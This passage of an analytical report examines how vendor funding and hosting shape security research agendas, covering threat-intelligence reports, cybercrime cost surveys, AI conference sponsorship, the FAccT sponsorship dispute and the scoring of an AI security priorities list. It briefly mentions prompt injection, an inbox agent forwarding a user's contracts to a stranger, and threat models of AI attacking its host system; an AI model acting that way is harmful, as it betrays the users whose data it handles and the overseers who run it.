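| Main focus | 22 (3.5%) |
| Secondary focus | 30 (5%) |
| Mentioned in passing | 30 (5%) |
| Not mentioned | 547 (87%) |

Other counts were consistent with this. The Citizen Lab detected commercial spyware infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018, but only eight of the 629 commercial reports tracked the spyware's use against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society. When commercial reports attributed an attack on civil society to a government, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centers named one of those three in 6 of 17 cases, and in the rest they named governments such as Ethiopia's, Mexico's and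 Saudi Arabia's.

Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the reports' purpose. A threat intelligence firm publishes some reports for free, sells more detailed ones to subscribers and charges a premium for custom protection. Buyers can't easily judge how good the protection is, as Anderson and Grigg both argued, so a firm displays its skill indirectly. A detailed account of a dramatic break-in at a famous target suggests that the firm that worked it out could also protect the reader's company. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the security firm Kaspersky, said such reports were intended as a "PR-coup" that attracts customers and earns the industry's respect.

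If this is right, firms should prefer reports with an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker. Activists usually fail on at least two of these counts. They have little money to spend on protection, and because their defenses are poor, attackers can use cheap, familiar methods on them. The researchers tested the idea on three operations that the Citizen Lab had investigated:

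- **An operation that should have attracted a lot of coverage.** Hackers stole a journalist's emails, inserted false material and published the result. The Citizen Lab found circumstantial evidence pointing to APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. APT28 featured in 57 commercial reports, of which 15 mentioned civil society and two made it a priority. None described the technique of doctoring leaked documents, although one briefly noted alleged alterations.
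- **An operation that should have attracted almost none.** An unknown group tried to steal the passwords of Tibetan activists on a budget of about $1,000. No firm had reported on the group. Six months after the Citizen Lab did, the firm Recorded Future covered a more sophisticated campaign against Tibetans and attributed it to the same attacker.
- **An operation in between.** A moderately well-known group attacked Tibetan activists as well as governments and companies. Five commercial reports covered the group and none mentioned the activists.

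The third case is the most convincing because the theory made no strong prediction about how much coverage the group would get, and the activists still went unmentioned. The second case is less convincing. The researchers counted a commercial report on attacks against Tibetans as support for the theory because the attackers had become more skilled, although the report looks like evidence against it. This is fair, since they had named sophistication as a criterion beforehand, but with three criteria available, few outcomes would have counted against the theory.

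### Other reasons for the gap

The simplest rival explanation is that about 13% of targeted attacks do hit civil society. Nobody knows the true share. The researchers had decided in advance that a small share of reports on civil society would confirm their hypothesis and a majority would refute it, so they would have counted 13% as confirmation even if it were accurate.

The Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one APT28 campaign, and SecureWorks, a commercial firm, put the share at 36% in another. If each report on APT28 had described five victims picked at random, between 69% and 89% of the reports would have included someone from civil society, but only 26% did. Reports don't pick victims at random, since one on the hacking of a ministry needn't mention journalists, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that firms were leaving out some civil society victims.

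A second explanation is that firms mostly see the networks of paying customers, so they can't report an attack on an activist whose computer they have never monitored. This is probably a large part of the answer. It is also commercial, but unlike advertising, it would lead firms to omit such attacks even if they gave no thought to marketing.

In a few cases the firms did have evidence that civil society was targeted. A report by the consultancy PwC on the third group cited the Citizen Lab's research but left out the activists. One by the security firm Trend Micro listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among the technical traces of an attack, but its text named only government, healthcare, transportation and high-tech targets. These are two reports out of 629, and a better test would compare the free reports with the private ones that firms sell to subscribers. If the private reports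 covered civil society more often, the firms would be choosing what to publicize, while matching rates would more likely mean that coverage is limited by what the firms see or what subscribers want to read.

The independent centers aren't a neutral benchmark either, because many of them exist to study attacks on civil society. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge this and use the centers' reports only to show that firms miss real attacks. The comparison supports that conclusion, but it can't show how many attacks firms miss.

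The authors also have a conflict of interest by the definition used earlier, as the firms do through their sales. Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, whose investigations supply all three case studies, and the paper urges foundations to pay more attention to threats against civil society. The researchers did publish their dataset, so a skeptic could recode it.

Politics may explain better than marketing which hackers security firms choose to report on. Yoffe, Matania and Sommer (2025), in *The rise of responsible behavior*, studied what Western security firms published about Western hackers between 2010 and 2022. Over that period, the reports became fewer and less detailed. Business motives drove the decision to publish in the early years, which they call an "Age of Innocence," but firms later gave increasing weight to geopolitics.

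This complicates the advertising theory, because exposing a sophisticated Western operation should be excellent publicity for a security firm. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel that caused physical damage in Iran. Most of the public evidence about it came from security firms. If firms now avoid such subjects, they are giving up that publicity. Maschmeyer and colleagues could reply that a firm whose best customers include Western governments has a commercial reason not to expose their operations. Western agencies may also have become better at hiding, which would leave firms with less to report. In any case, a company hosting a meeting on AI security might steer it away from a subject for reasons unrelated to any product.

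Maschmeyer and colleagues look to foundations and universities to fund the free reporting that firms neglect. Governments would normally be the obvious funders, but they carry out many of the attacks on civil society. The researchers also welcome the free services that some firms offer activists, but don't expect these to change the industry's priorities.

### Counting losses, and a defense nobody sells

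Agendas also depend on how costly people think a problem is, and many cost estimates come from surveys, some of them by companies that sell protection. In 2011 Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* why such estimates are unreliable. If a survey asks 1,000 people what they lost to cybercrime and scales the answers up to 200 million adults, each respondent represents 200,000 people, so one who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

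In an opinion poll, one false answer among 1,000 changes the result by a tenth of a percentage point. In a survey of losses, a handful of answers can supply most of the total because most people have no losses. Florêncio and Herley found evidence that this had happened in most of the surveys they examined. Errors also don't cancel out, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but nobody reports losing less than zero. Vendors have an obvious interest in a frightening total, but this method would probably produce one even for an honest vendor.

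Estimates of what cybercrime costs can depend heavily on who makes them, as a dispute in Britain shows. In 2011 Detica, a security company owned by the defense firm BAE Systems, worked with the UK Cabinet Office to estimate that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year. Many people doubted that figure. At the request of the Ministry of Defence, Ross Anderson and seven colleagues then wrote *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012). They chose not to add everything into one total, and for each type of crime they separated what criminals took, what victims lost indirectly and what everyone spent on defense.

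Old crimes that had moved online, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost a typical citizen a few hundred pounds, euros or dollars a year. Crimes that the internet had changed, such as card fraud, cost a few pounds, euros or dollars, and crimes that existed only because of computers cost less than one. For this last group, indirect losses and defense could cost ten times what the criminals earned. For example, a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. If other spammers earned at the same rate, the world spent over $120 on prevention for each dollar that spammers made.

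The study concluded that societies should spend less on products bought in anticipation of cybercrime, such as antivirus software and firewalls, and more on finding and imprisoning criminals. Under the coding rule used here, that means moving money from sellable defenses, such as antivirus software, to policing, which isn't sellable. A security company would have had little commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

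The spam figures alone don't prove it, however, because spammers might earn far more without the $1 billion spent on filters. The useful comparison is between the next million spent on filters and the next million spent on police. Anderson's team thought police would do better because a small number of gangs were behind many of the incidents. That seems plausible for gangs the police can reach, but less so for those whose governments won't hand them over.

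In 2019 the team repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*. By then about half of all property crime had moved online, and phones had replaced PCs as the device most people used. The team kept broadly the same recommendation and added that the authorities are particularly bad at prosecuting people who run the infrastructure that other criminals use.

The two British studies covered the same subject and appeared about a year apart, each with a government department involved. The main visible difference is who did the work, but the comparison isn't a natural experiment in hosting because the researchers weren't interchangeable. Anderson had published his argument about incentives in 2001, so a ministry that asked him could expect an answer along those lines. The ministry influenced the result by choosing whom to ask, as the Cabinet Office had done when it worked with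 Detica.

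## Counts of who pays for machine-learning conferences and what the research covers

Company money is fairly easy to trace in computer science because the main conferences publish their sponsors' names and the papers list their authors' employers. Wang (2026), in *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, collected the names of sponsors of 172 highly ranked conferences from 2000 to 2024, by hand from websites and printed proceedings. Excluding nonprofits, publishers and companies that only exhibited, Wang counted 19,124 sponsorship ties from 3,474 companies.

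Fewer than 20% of the companies account for 80% of the sponsorship ties, an average of at least 22 each, compared with fewer than two each for the rest. Sponsorship also varies by field. Machine learning and computer vision drew far more sponsors between 2015 and 2024 than before, and one vision conference in 2017 had over 100. Theory of computation, which studies what computers can do in principle, ranked last among the fields. Its conferences attracted no more sponsors each than in 2000, and fewer different companies took part.

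Wang scored conferences with an algorithm related to the one behind Google's early web rankings. A conference scores well if high-scoring companies sponsor it often, and a company scores well if it often sponsors high-scoring conferences. In machine learning, the conferences that companies favored were mostly also those with the highest academic standing, with a correlation of 0.77 between the sponsorship score and a measure of academic impact. In cybersecurity and privacy, the correlation was only 0.32, or 0.45 with a second measure based on citations. Security was also one of only four fields, out of twelve, that companies did not value more highly than academics did.

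Companies may therefore choose security conferences for reasons other than academic standing, such as how closely the talks relate to their products. But Wang didn't study their reasons, and the 0.32 correlation comes from 16 conferences, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

Wang's data record who gives money to whom but not how much, so a count of ties would treat large and small sponsors alike. FAccT, a conference on the fairness, accountability and transparency of computer systems, had seven corporate sponsors in 2022. According to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), three of them gave $75,000 each and Microsoft gave $5,000.

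Wang also did not measure what the papers at each conference were about, so the data can't show whether sponsors changed any field's topics. Wang thinks companies typically sponsor conferences whose topics already match their interests, which would be a selection effect. The count covers only established conferences. A company that wanted to influence security priorities might instead spend its money on a small invitation-only meeting, which would not be counted.

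### Company ties in the papers

Other researchers have looked for company ties in the papers themselves. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched the text of 10,772 papers from three leading conferences. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, labeled the authors' employers in 58,687 papers on language processing. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, with two colleagues, used the funding that authors acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. The results depend heavily on what counts as a tie:

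| Study | What counts as a tie | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff and Meding, 2015–2019 | An acknowledgment that names a company, in a paper with only academic authors | 15–20% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg, 2000–2024 | At least one author who works for a company | 28% overall, more than a third in 2024 |
| Gnewuch and Ruas, 1998–2022 | Acknowledged funding from a company | 0.6% in 1998, 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |

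Two of these studies cover the same language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP, where about a third of the papers had an author from a company but only 11% acknowledged company funding. The gap makes sense because employees don't usually list their salary as funding. Acknowledgments also miss free computing time and anything authors forget to mention. Hagendorff and Meding found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three of the papers they examined.

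Counting papers by their authors' employers can also mislead. Bosten and Kleinberg treat any paper with a company author as having a conflict of interest. Their reasoning concerns academics who also work for a company, but their count includes papers that a professor and a company engineer wrote together, even if neither has two employers. Nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had an author from outside industry. Hagendorff and Meding's list of company names includes the Vector Institute, a Canadian research center that gets only about a third of its money from industry.

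The growth in company authorship is clearer than its overall level. At the three conferences, the share of papers with both academic and company authors rose by 3.6 percentage points a year, while the share with only academic authors fell by 2.9 points. In language processing, the share with company authors stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. But acknowledged company funding has slipped since 2020. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies now rely more on their own websites and preprints. OpenAI, for example, didn't need a conference to get attention for ChatGPT. Public and nonprofit funders supported 51% of the papers in Gnewuch and Ruas's data, about five times the companies' share.

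Company-funded papers are cited more than others, with a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funders and 10 for those with none. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of those with other funding, but this comparison exaggerates the gap. They seem to have divided each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations) by its number of papers. A group's h-index grows roughly with the square root of its size, so dividing by size gives smaller groups higher percentages. If the 25,190 papers with other funding had numbered 4,801, like the company-funded ones, their figure would have been about 8%. The medians don't have this problem and still show an advantage for company-funded papers, but a smaller one than 12 to 4.

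Citations matter for agendas because researchers build on what they read, but the companies' lead in citations has innocent explanations. Some of the papers describe free tools that much of the field uses, such as Meta's PyTorch software. Companies also hire researchers who are already successful, as Hagendorff and Meding point out. In that case the lead is a selection effect, like the one that arose when drug companies chose researchers whose methods suited them.

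### Whether companies study different things

Counting industry ties can't show whether companies steer research unless someone also counts topics. Hagendorff and Meding did this by searching for "adversarial", a word used both for attacks that fool AI systems and for a popular way of generating images, and "reinforcement", as in learning by trial and error. These terms were about 11.5 percentage points more common in company papers, and at two of the three conferences, academic papers lagged roughly two years behind. The lag could mean that companies set the trend or that they spotted it sooner.

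They also searched for terms related to social impact, including "privacy", "security" and "fairness", and expected academics to use them more. The two groups differed by only about 3 points. This is a useful check on the assumption that universities care about society and companies don't, but the method is crude. The search covered reference lists, so a paper could be counted for citing one article on privacy. It also counted a paper on hiding data from hackers the same way as one on whether a company should collect the data.

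Gnewuch and Ruas compared the fields that papers cite. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in papers with none. Company-funded work is therefore slightly narrower, but only by two points compared with work that had other funding. They also describe company-funded research as insular because it cites other company-funded research more than average, but in their figures the other two groups cited research from their own group even more disproportionately.

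The difference is sharper in safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. From 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, the study identified 1,178 on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories with the help of an OpenAI model. A paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

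The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on making models behave as intended and testing them before release. Their attention to bias had faded, leaving that subject to academics. Strauss and colleagues also searched for work on high-stakes issues that arise once people use a system, such as misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial uses, and legal liability, and found that only 4% of company papers dealt with them. They attribute this to commercial incentives, since a company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product invites lawsuits and regulation.

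The universities did little better, at 6%, so most of the neglect can't be directly due to who employs the researchers. Companies may still contribute indirectly, because they hold the records of how people use their systems, and outsiders have trouble studying that use without them. If so, comparing companies with universities would understate the companies' influence.

Strauss and colleagues could count only what companies published. They note that companies increasingly keep findings internal, so a company may have studied misinformation at length without releasing a paper. They also had a position to defend, since their AI Disclosures Project, which three foundations support, advocates giving outside researchers more company data. In the companies' favor, they found that safety made up 15% to 18% of company papers and 12% to 13% of university papers, depending on whether their totals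 already include the safety papers.

This pattern doesn't fit a simple preference for sellable defenses, because firms can charge for monitoring a system after release, yet the companies published little about that stage. A better explanation may be that all five sell or distribute AI models, so they gain more from showing that a model is safe to release than from documenting what went wrong afterwards. A company that sells only monitoring would have the opposite incentive.

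*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) suggests how company money can shift the topic of research without changing any result. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage users from sharing false posts. The nudges may well work, but research on them treats misinformation as a problem of users' behavior and draws attention away from how the platforms choose what to show. The paper argues from examples and doesn't count how many researchers changed direction. O'Connor also co-wrote the work on industrial distraction discussed earlier, so the paper applies that theory and isn't independent support for it.

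### Workshops that company researchers organize

Workshop organizers choose the subject and the speakers, so a company whose researchers organize a workshop is more like a host than a sponsor. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies control discussion in this way.

At NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organizer who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on finance that featured the heads of AI at four big banks. If half of all potential organizers had a background in large technology companies, a random group of five would include at least one of them 97% of the time, so the count doesn't show that these companies chose the workshops' subjects.

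Abdalla and Abdalla also checked the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company. The funding of another 16 was unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The share among all professors working on AI was also 58%, which suggests that the companies funded AI researchers in general and did not single out those who study ethics. Counting graduate fellowships and past jobs, including internships, raised the figure for ethics researchers to 32 of 33, but this broader count is weaker evidence of influence because a summer internship ten years ago gives very little reason to expect someone to favor a company today.

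Abdalla and Abdalla give more specific examples of agenda control. In one, Google researchers organized a workshop on federated learning, a way to train a model on many people's phones without collecting their raw data in one place. Abdalla and Abdalla say the workshop focused more on keeping data safe from adversaries than on privacy as a human right. The distinction matters for security agendas because federated learning is a good way for a company to learn from data safely, but it doesn't address whether the company should learn from that data.

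However, they cite a single online post for this account, and a workshop about a technique will discuss what the technique does. To show that the host steered the discussion, someone would need to compare it with a workshop on the same subject run by another host. As with the Coca-Cola panels, the subject may have determined most of the discussion.

Abdalla and Abdalla's other example is a conference on competition law that Google planned and sponsored. They cite a book by the journalist Rana Foroohar, who wrote that the company invited a "token Google critic" to give some appearance of balance. However, that meeting was for policy makers and did not set research priorities.

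None of this depends on the paper's comparison with the tobacco industry. Abdalla and Abdalla say they use tobacco partly as a guide to what to look for and partly to provoke a negative gut reaction, because early readers couldn't see how funding might sway research. They acknowledge that people generally think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the harms of AI are harder to identify than deaths from smoking. The comparison may persuade readers to take the question seriously, but it isn't evidence about what happened at NeurIPS. Lawyers secretly ran many tobacco symposia, and Abdalla and Abdalla present no evidence of anything similar at the workshops.

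They point out that Google itself has used a version of their argument. When the Campaign for Accountability criticized Google's payments to academics, the company questioned the work because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group.

### The dispute over sponsors at FAccT

FAccT participants have argued about sponsorship more openly than those at most conferences, partly because the conference's papers often criticize its sponsors. In 2021 FAccT published a paper by Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models. Gebru had been a researcher at Google until December 2020, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that the company fired her after she refused to retract the paper. By the end of 2021, members of FAccT's steering committee were debating sponsorship by email, and a group had sent the organizers a letter of concern.

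*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argues against company involvement. FAccT's 2021 sponsors included Google DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Twitter, along with several foundations. At least nine members of the steering committee worked for technology firms, while few organizers came mainly from civil rights or activist groups. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), which reports an anonymous survey of 60 authors, reviewers and organizers, quotes similar worries. One respondent wrote that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research."

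The main example in Young and colleagues' paper is an audit of Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics paid for the audit and set its scope, and four of the audit paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive. The auditors tested whether the software met a US guideline under which each group's pass rate must be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. If 50% of men passed, for example, at least 40% of women had to pass. The software met the standard, FAccT accepted the audit paper, and Pymetrics advertised its product as independently audited.

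The authors disclosed all of this in the published paper, and nobody has shown that the results were wrong. Young and colleagues object that the company narrowed the question. The audit accepted the company's definition of fairness and left out, for instance, whether a rejected applicant could challenge the decision. Young and colleagues also doubt that the paper would have appeared if the software had failed. The vendor clearly gained a selling point from a research meeting, and the case resembles the security evaluations that Anderson criticized, in which vendors paid the testers.

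Young and colleagues' broader claim, that company influence shuts out criticism, is harder to assess. FAccT itself published their attack on the conference. They also describe a 2020 event where activists ran tables and workshops in a venue that Google's AI ethics team had rented, and call it the most successful example of activist perspectives at the conference. They argue that the event made Google look radical, and that publishing critics beside company-funded work gives a false impression of consensus. Both points could be true. But if the presence and the absence of critics both count as signs of capture, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim.

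In 2022 the steering committee voted on potential sponsors and turned down Google and Meta. It accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, and the same amount from Amazon. Barocas and Hildebrandt, who reviewed the policy at the conference's request, concluded that such votes risk punishing whichever company has been in the news, even if other sponsors are much like it. They also found that 18 of the committee's 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference. Seven of the 18 were at Microsoft. Barocas was also there and acknowledged his conflict of interest.

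Sponsors contributed $365,000 to FAccT in 2022, 71% of it from companies, and registration fees brought in $187,000. Barocas and Hildebrandt estimated in their review that without sponsors the conference would have fallen nearly $200,000 short of its essential costs. But the items they list as essential add up to $336,500, which would have left a gap of about $150,000. Closing that gap would have required 80% more revenue from fees or money from the Association for Computing Machinery, the society behind the conference. Both shortfall figures exclude the $190,000 that FAccT spent on travel and accessibility grants.

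Refusing company money can therefore also change who attends. Without those grants, fewer students, activists and researchers from poorer countries could come, and they are among the people most likely to raise questions that a company wouldn't. Foundations could replace the money, but Barocas and Hildebrandt point out that many foundations hold shares in the same companies, and that the conference would compete with civil society groups for grants.

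FAccT's rules forbid sponsors to influence the papers, speakers or committees, or to decide how the conference spends their money. Similarly, drug companies paid for the Harvard course at Pri-Med, but a faculty committee chose the topics, and the program stayed broad. If FAccT works the same way, the company researchers among its organizers matter more than the sponsors. None of the work on FAccT compares its topics before and after the 2022 vote, which would be one way to find out whether Google's and Meta's money made a difference.

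### What companies bring to the field

The strongest argument for company involvement is that much AI research would be impossible without it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) reports that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defense academic AI research in 2021, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. By 2024, companies were producing 90% of notable AI models. They also have far more data than universities and see which problems arise when millions of people use a system. A university group working alone might spend years on an attack that no real attacker uses.

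Companies also learn from academics. Wang cites Baruffaldi and Poege's *Like stars: How firms learn at scientific conferences* (2025) as evidence that large technology firms increasingly treated conferences as strategic platforms from about 2005, when sponsorship was spreading fastest. A firm that attends to learn has good reason to want an honest program, since it would learn nothing from hearing its own views repeated. Sponsors with this motive may be following the field. Wang's finding that companies moved into machine learning as it boomed would fit this explanation as well as the idea that their money created the boom.

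But such help can change priorities even if the company attaches no conditions. Suppose a cloud provider gave free computing time to every laboratory that asked, whatever its topic. A group that trains large detectors of malicious messages would benefit greatly, while a group that writes criteria for when not to deploy an AI agent would hardly benefit. The first group would publish faster and attract more students. Gnewuch and Ruas find that company-funded work leans toward fields that need a lot of data and computing, while research with public or nonprofit funding leans more toward theory.

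Recruitment could have a similar effect. FAccT offers sponsors the contact details of attendees who agree to share them, and Barocas and Hildebrandt list the head start this gives sponsors in hiring as a risk of sponsorship. A student who leaves a conference with three job offers to work on filters will probably study filters, even if the organizers ignored the sponsors when choosing talks.

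## A vendor-designed AI security agenda examined step by step

A company that sponsors a conference influences its field indirectly, through hiring, grants and goodwill. A ranked list of priorities has a more direct influence because funders and students can act on it immediately. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) ranks the most important and most cost-effective work in AI security. It explains its method and includes enough numbers for an outsider to check much of it. That openness makes the agenda easy to criticize, and a less open one might appear to have fewer flaws.

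Irregular and RAND ran the project. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, sells red-teaming, model evaluations, security assessments and audits to governments and to the labs that build the most advanced AI models. RAND is a nonprofit research institute best known for its work on US defense policy. The first author works at Irregular, each organization supplied one of the two senior authors, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. This report treats both as joint hosts, though only Irregular had security services to sell.

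### Subject, guests and starting list

The hosts defined AI security as the overlap between cybersecurity and AI, and concentrated on "frontier" systems, the most capable ones. A handful of labs own those systems, and several of those labs are Irregular's customers. The subject also fits RAND's work on threats from hostile states. Several of the final recommendations are for the US government to help protect the labs by deterring foreign thieves, sharing the cost of security, vetting staff and passing on classified warnings. The agenda gives less attention to harms such as an inbox agent forwarding someone's contracts to a stranger. Prompt injection comes up under two of the 18 priority areas, but no area is devoted to it or to when not to deploy an agent.

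The hosts recruited through professional networks and direct outreach, in three rounds:

- They invited 30 people to early interviews, and five took part: two government officials, one person from industry and two from nonprofits.
- Fourteen people attended the workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society.
- About 20 invitations produced seven more experts, who estimated how hard each project would be.

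Gekker and colleagues don't name the participants' employers, so the seven from industry could work for Irregular's customers, its rivals or neither. The participants' jobs may matter as much as their employers. Eight of the 14 were specialists in cybersecurity and AI, who may favor the kinds of defenses they work on, much as medical practitioners tend to favor the procedures they perform.

The researchers then drew up a starting list of 60 projects, or 12 per hour-long interview, so some of the ideas probably came from the researchers themselves. Workshop participants received the list in advance and brainstormed additions on the day. After the researchers merged duplicates, there were 68 projects to score, only eight more than at the start. Participants may have added more than eight, since merging also removed projects, but there is no published record of which projects they added.

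### How ratings became rankings

Each participant privately rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5, and only then discussed the ratings in small groups. This order limits the pull toward the group's median that Carpenter and colleagues measured among clinicians. The researchers then converted the ratings:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted score | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

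A project's importance is the average of its converted scores. Gekker and colleagues say the converted scores match the wording of the guide that participants used. If the guide described a 5 as roughly ten times as valuable as a 4, the conversion is more faithful than a plain average would be. But they don't print the guide or say whether they chose the numbers before seeing any ratings.

Cost-effectiveness (CE) combines importance with the seven experts' estimates of effort and with a count of existing work:

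CE = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Two researchers searched public sources for existing efforts that were aimed at the project and large enough to make real progress. The "+1" counts the new effort someone might start, and the formula divides the credit equally among all the efforts. For example, a project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 5 scores 8 if nobody is working on it, 4 if one team is and 2 if three are.

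The cost-effectiveness ranking mostly reflects which projects looked cheap and neglected, because the divisor varies far more than importance does. Among the 20 projects with published scores, importance varies by a factor of about five, from 8.75 to 46.89. The divisor, recovered by dividing importance by cost-effectiveness, runs from about 4 for a free online hub of security resources to around 2,000 for confidential computing (hardware that shields data even while a chip is working on it).

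Whether a project looks neglected depends on its wording. Many firms already sell red-teaming of AI systems, as Gekker and colleagues note, but the item on the list was a *specification* for "top-tier" red-teaming, and far fewer people have tried to write one. If the researchers found no existing efforts to do so, a broader wording that turned up four would have lowered the project's score from 1.27 to 0.25 and kept it off the list. Whoever words the items can therefore move them up or down without meaning to.

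### What one vote can do

Changing one rating from 4 to 5 adds 90 points to a project's total. If all 14 participants rated the project, its average rises by 6.4 points. But participants could skip projects, and the published averages imply that between eight and 14 people rated each one. The same change raises the average by 7.5 points with 12 raters and by 11 with eight.

The ten highest importance scores span only 11.7 points, from 46.89 to 35.20, and the top three are within a point of each other. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first, apparently with scores from nine raters. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have come seventh. Even if the raters were a random sample of experts, the standard error of a typical average in the top ten would be about 13 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place.

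The effect on cost-effectiveness can be even larger. Gekker and colleagues report the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of each selected project's converted scores, which are usually enough to work out the individual ratings. The resource hub's average of 8.75 and standard deviation of 27.82 fit only one combination of ratings from its 12 raters: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. The single 5 supplied 100 of the project's 105 points and put the hub first on cost-effectiveness.

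| Project | CE score | Raters who gave it a 5 | CE score if one of them had given it a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource hub | 2.29 | 1 of 12 | 0.33 |
| Auditing protocols | 1.74 | 4 of 12 | 1.39 |
| Red-teaming specifications | 1.27 | 2 of 13 | 0.78 |
| Incident response playbooks | 1.00 | 1 of 12 | 0.35 |
| Risk management framework for agents | 0.84 | 4 of 14 | 0.68 |

The eleventh-ranked project scored 0.48, so the hub and the playbooks would both have dropped off the list. So would each of the five projects ranked sixth to tenth, although the incident-reporting project, at 0.47, would have only just missed the cut.

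Only three of the ten projects would have stayed on the list after losing one rating of 5, and two of them, auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications, match Irregular's services. Both would also have stayed on the list if the 1-to-5 ratings had simply been averaged. Red-teaming specifications would have ranked third on cost-effectiveness, behind the hub and the playbooks, and auditing fourth. The conversion made more difference to auditing's rank on importance, raising it from fourteenth to eighth among the 20 projects, because four people gave it a 5 and two gave it a 2.

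### Coding the 18 areas

The hosts took the ten highest-scoring projects on each measure, merged three similar information-sharing projects, and added the project ranked eleventh on cost-effectiveness to keep the two lists balanced. This produced 18 priority areas. The table applies the three-way rule to them, with Irregular as the host that has something to sell. "Form open" marks areas that could lead to either a free design or a paid product. The last column gives the company that could gain from the recommendation, according to the authors' disclosure.

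| Priority area | Importance | CE | Code | Company that could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | Sellable by the host | Irregular |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 | Sellable by the host | Irregular |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | Sellable by others | |
| AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | 0.12 | Sellable by others | |
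| Tamper-proof hardware for storing models | 35.54 | 0.03 | Sellable by others | |
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | Not sellable | |
| Information and incident sharing (best scores of the merged projects) | 46.75 | 0.59 | Not sellable | |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 | Not sellable (form open) | Watertight AI |
| Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | 0.17 | Not sellable (form open) | Irregular |
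| Mathematical proofs of security properties | 35.20 | 0.03 | Not sellable (form open) | Watertight AI |
| Risk management framework for agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | Not sellable | Watertight AI |
| Security standards | 32.50 | 0.54 | Not sellable | Irregular |
| Threat models of AI that attacks its host system | 29.13 | 0.65 | Not sellable (form open) | |
| Government background checks for lab staff | 24.20 | 0.48 | Not sellable | |
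| Standard vocabulary | 15.20 | 0.51 | Not sellable | |
| Analysis of effects on society | 13.18 | 0.53 | Not sellable | |
| Incident response playbooks | 11.50 | 1.00 | Not sellable | |
| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | Not sellable | |

Irregular, the host, could sell defenses in two of the 18 areas, others could in three, and the remaining 13 are not sellable. Counting those two is a judgment call. A specification is a free document, but the protection comes from the audit or red-team exercise that follows it, and Irregular sells both. The count for Irregular would fall to zero if only the documents were coded and rise to four if the disclosure were followed. A fifth area, on AI that attacks the system it runs on, is arguable because it calls for controlled experiments much like Irregular's main service, which Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) describes as a closed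 environment that puts AI models through extreme scenarios.

The two top-ranked items, a free library and a government deterrence policy, would be hard to sell. A company setting the agenda alone would be unlikely to have chosen them, although a deterrence policy would help protect the labs that hire Irregular.

### From the vote to the published text

The vote settled the areas and their order. Subject experts then wrote two or three pages on each, drawing on their own knowledge as well as the workshop. Irregular and RAND staff co-wrote some of these sections and reviewed all of them. The specific projects a funder might pay for therefore come mostly from the writers.

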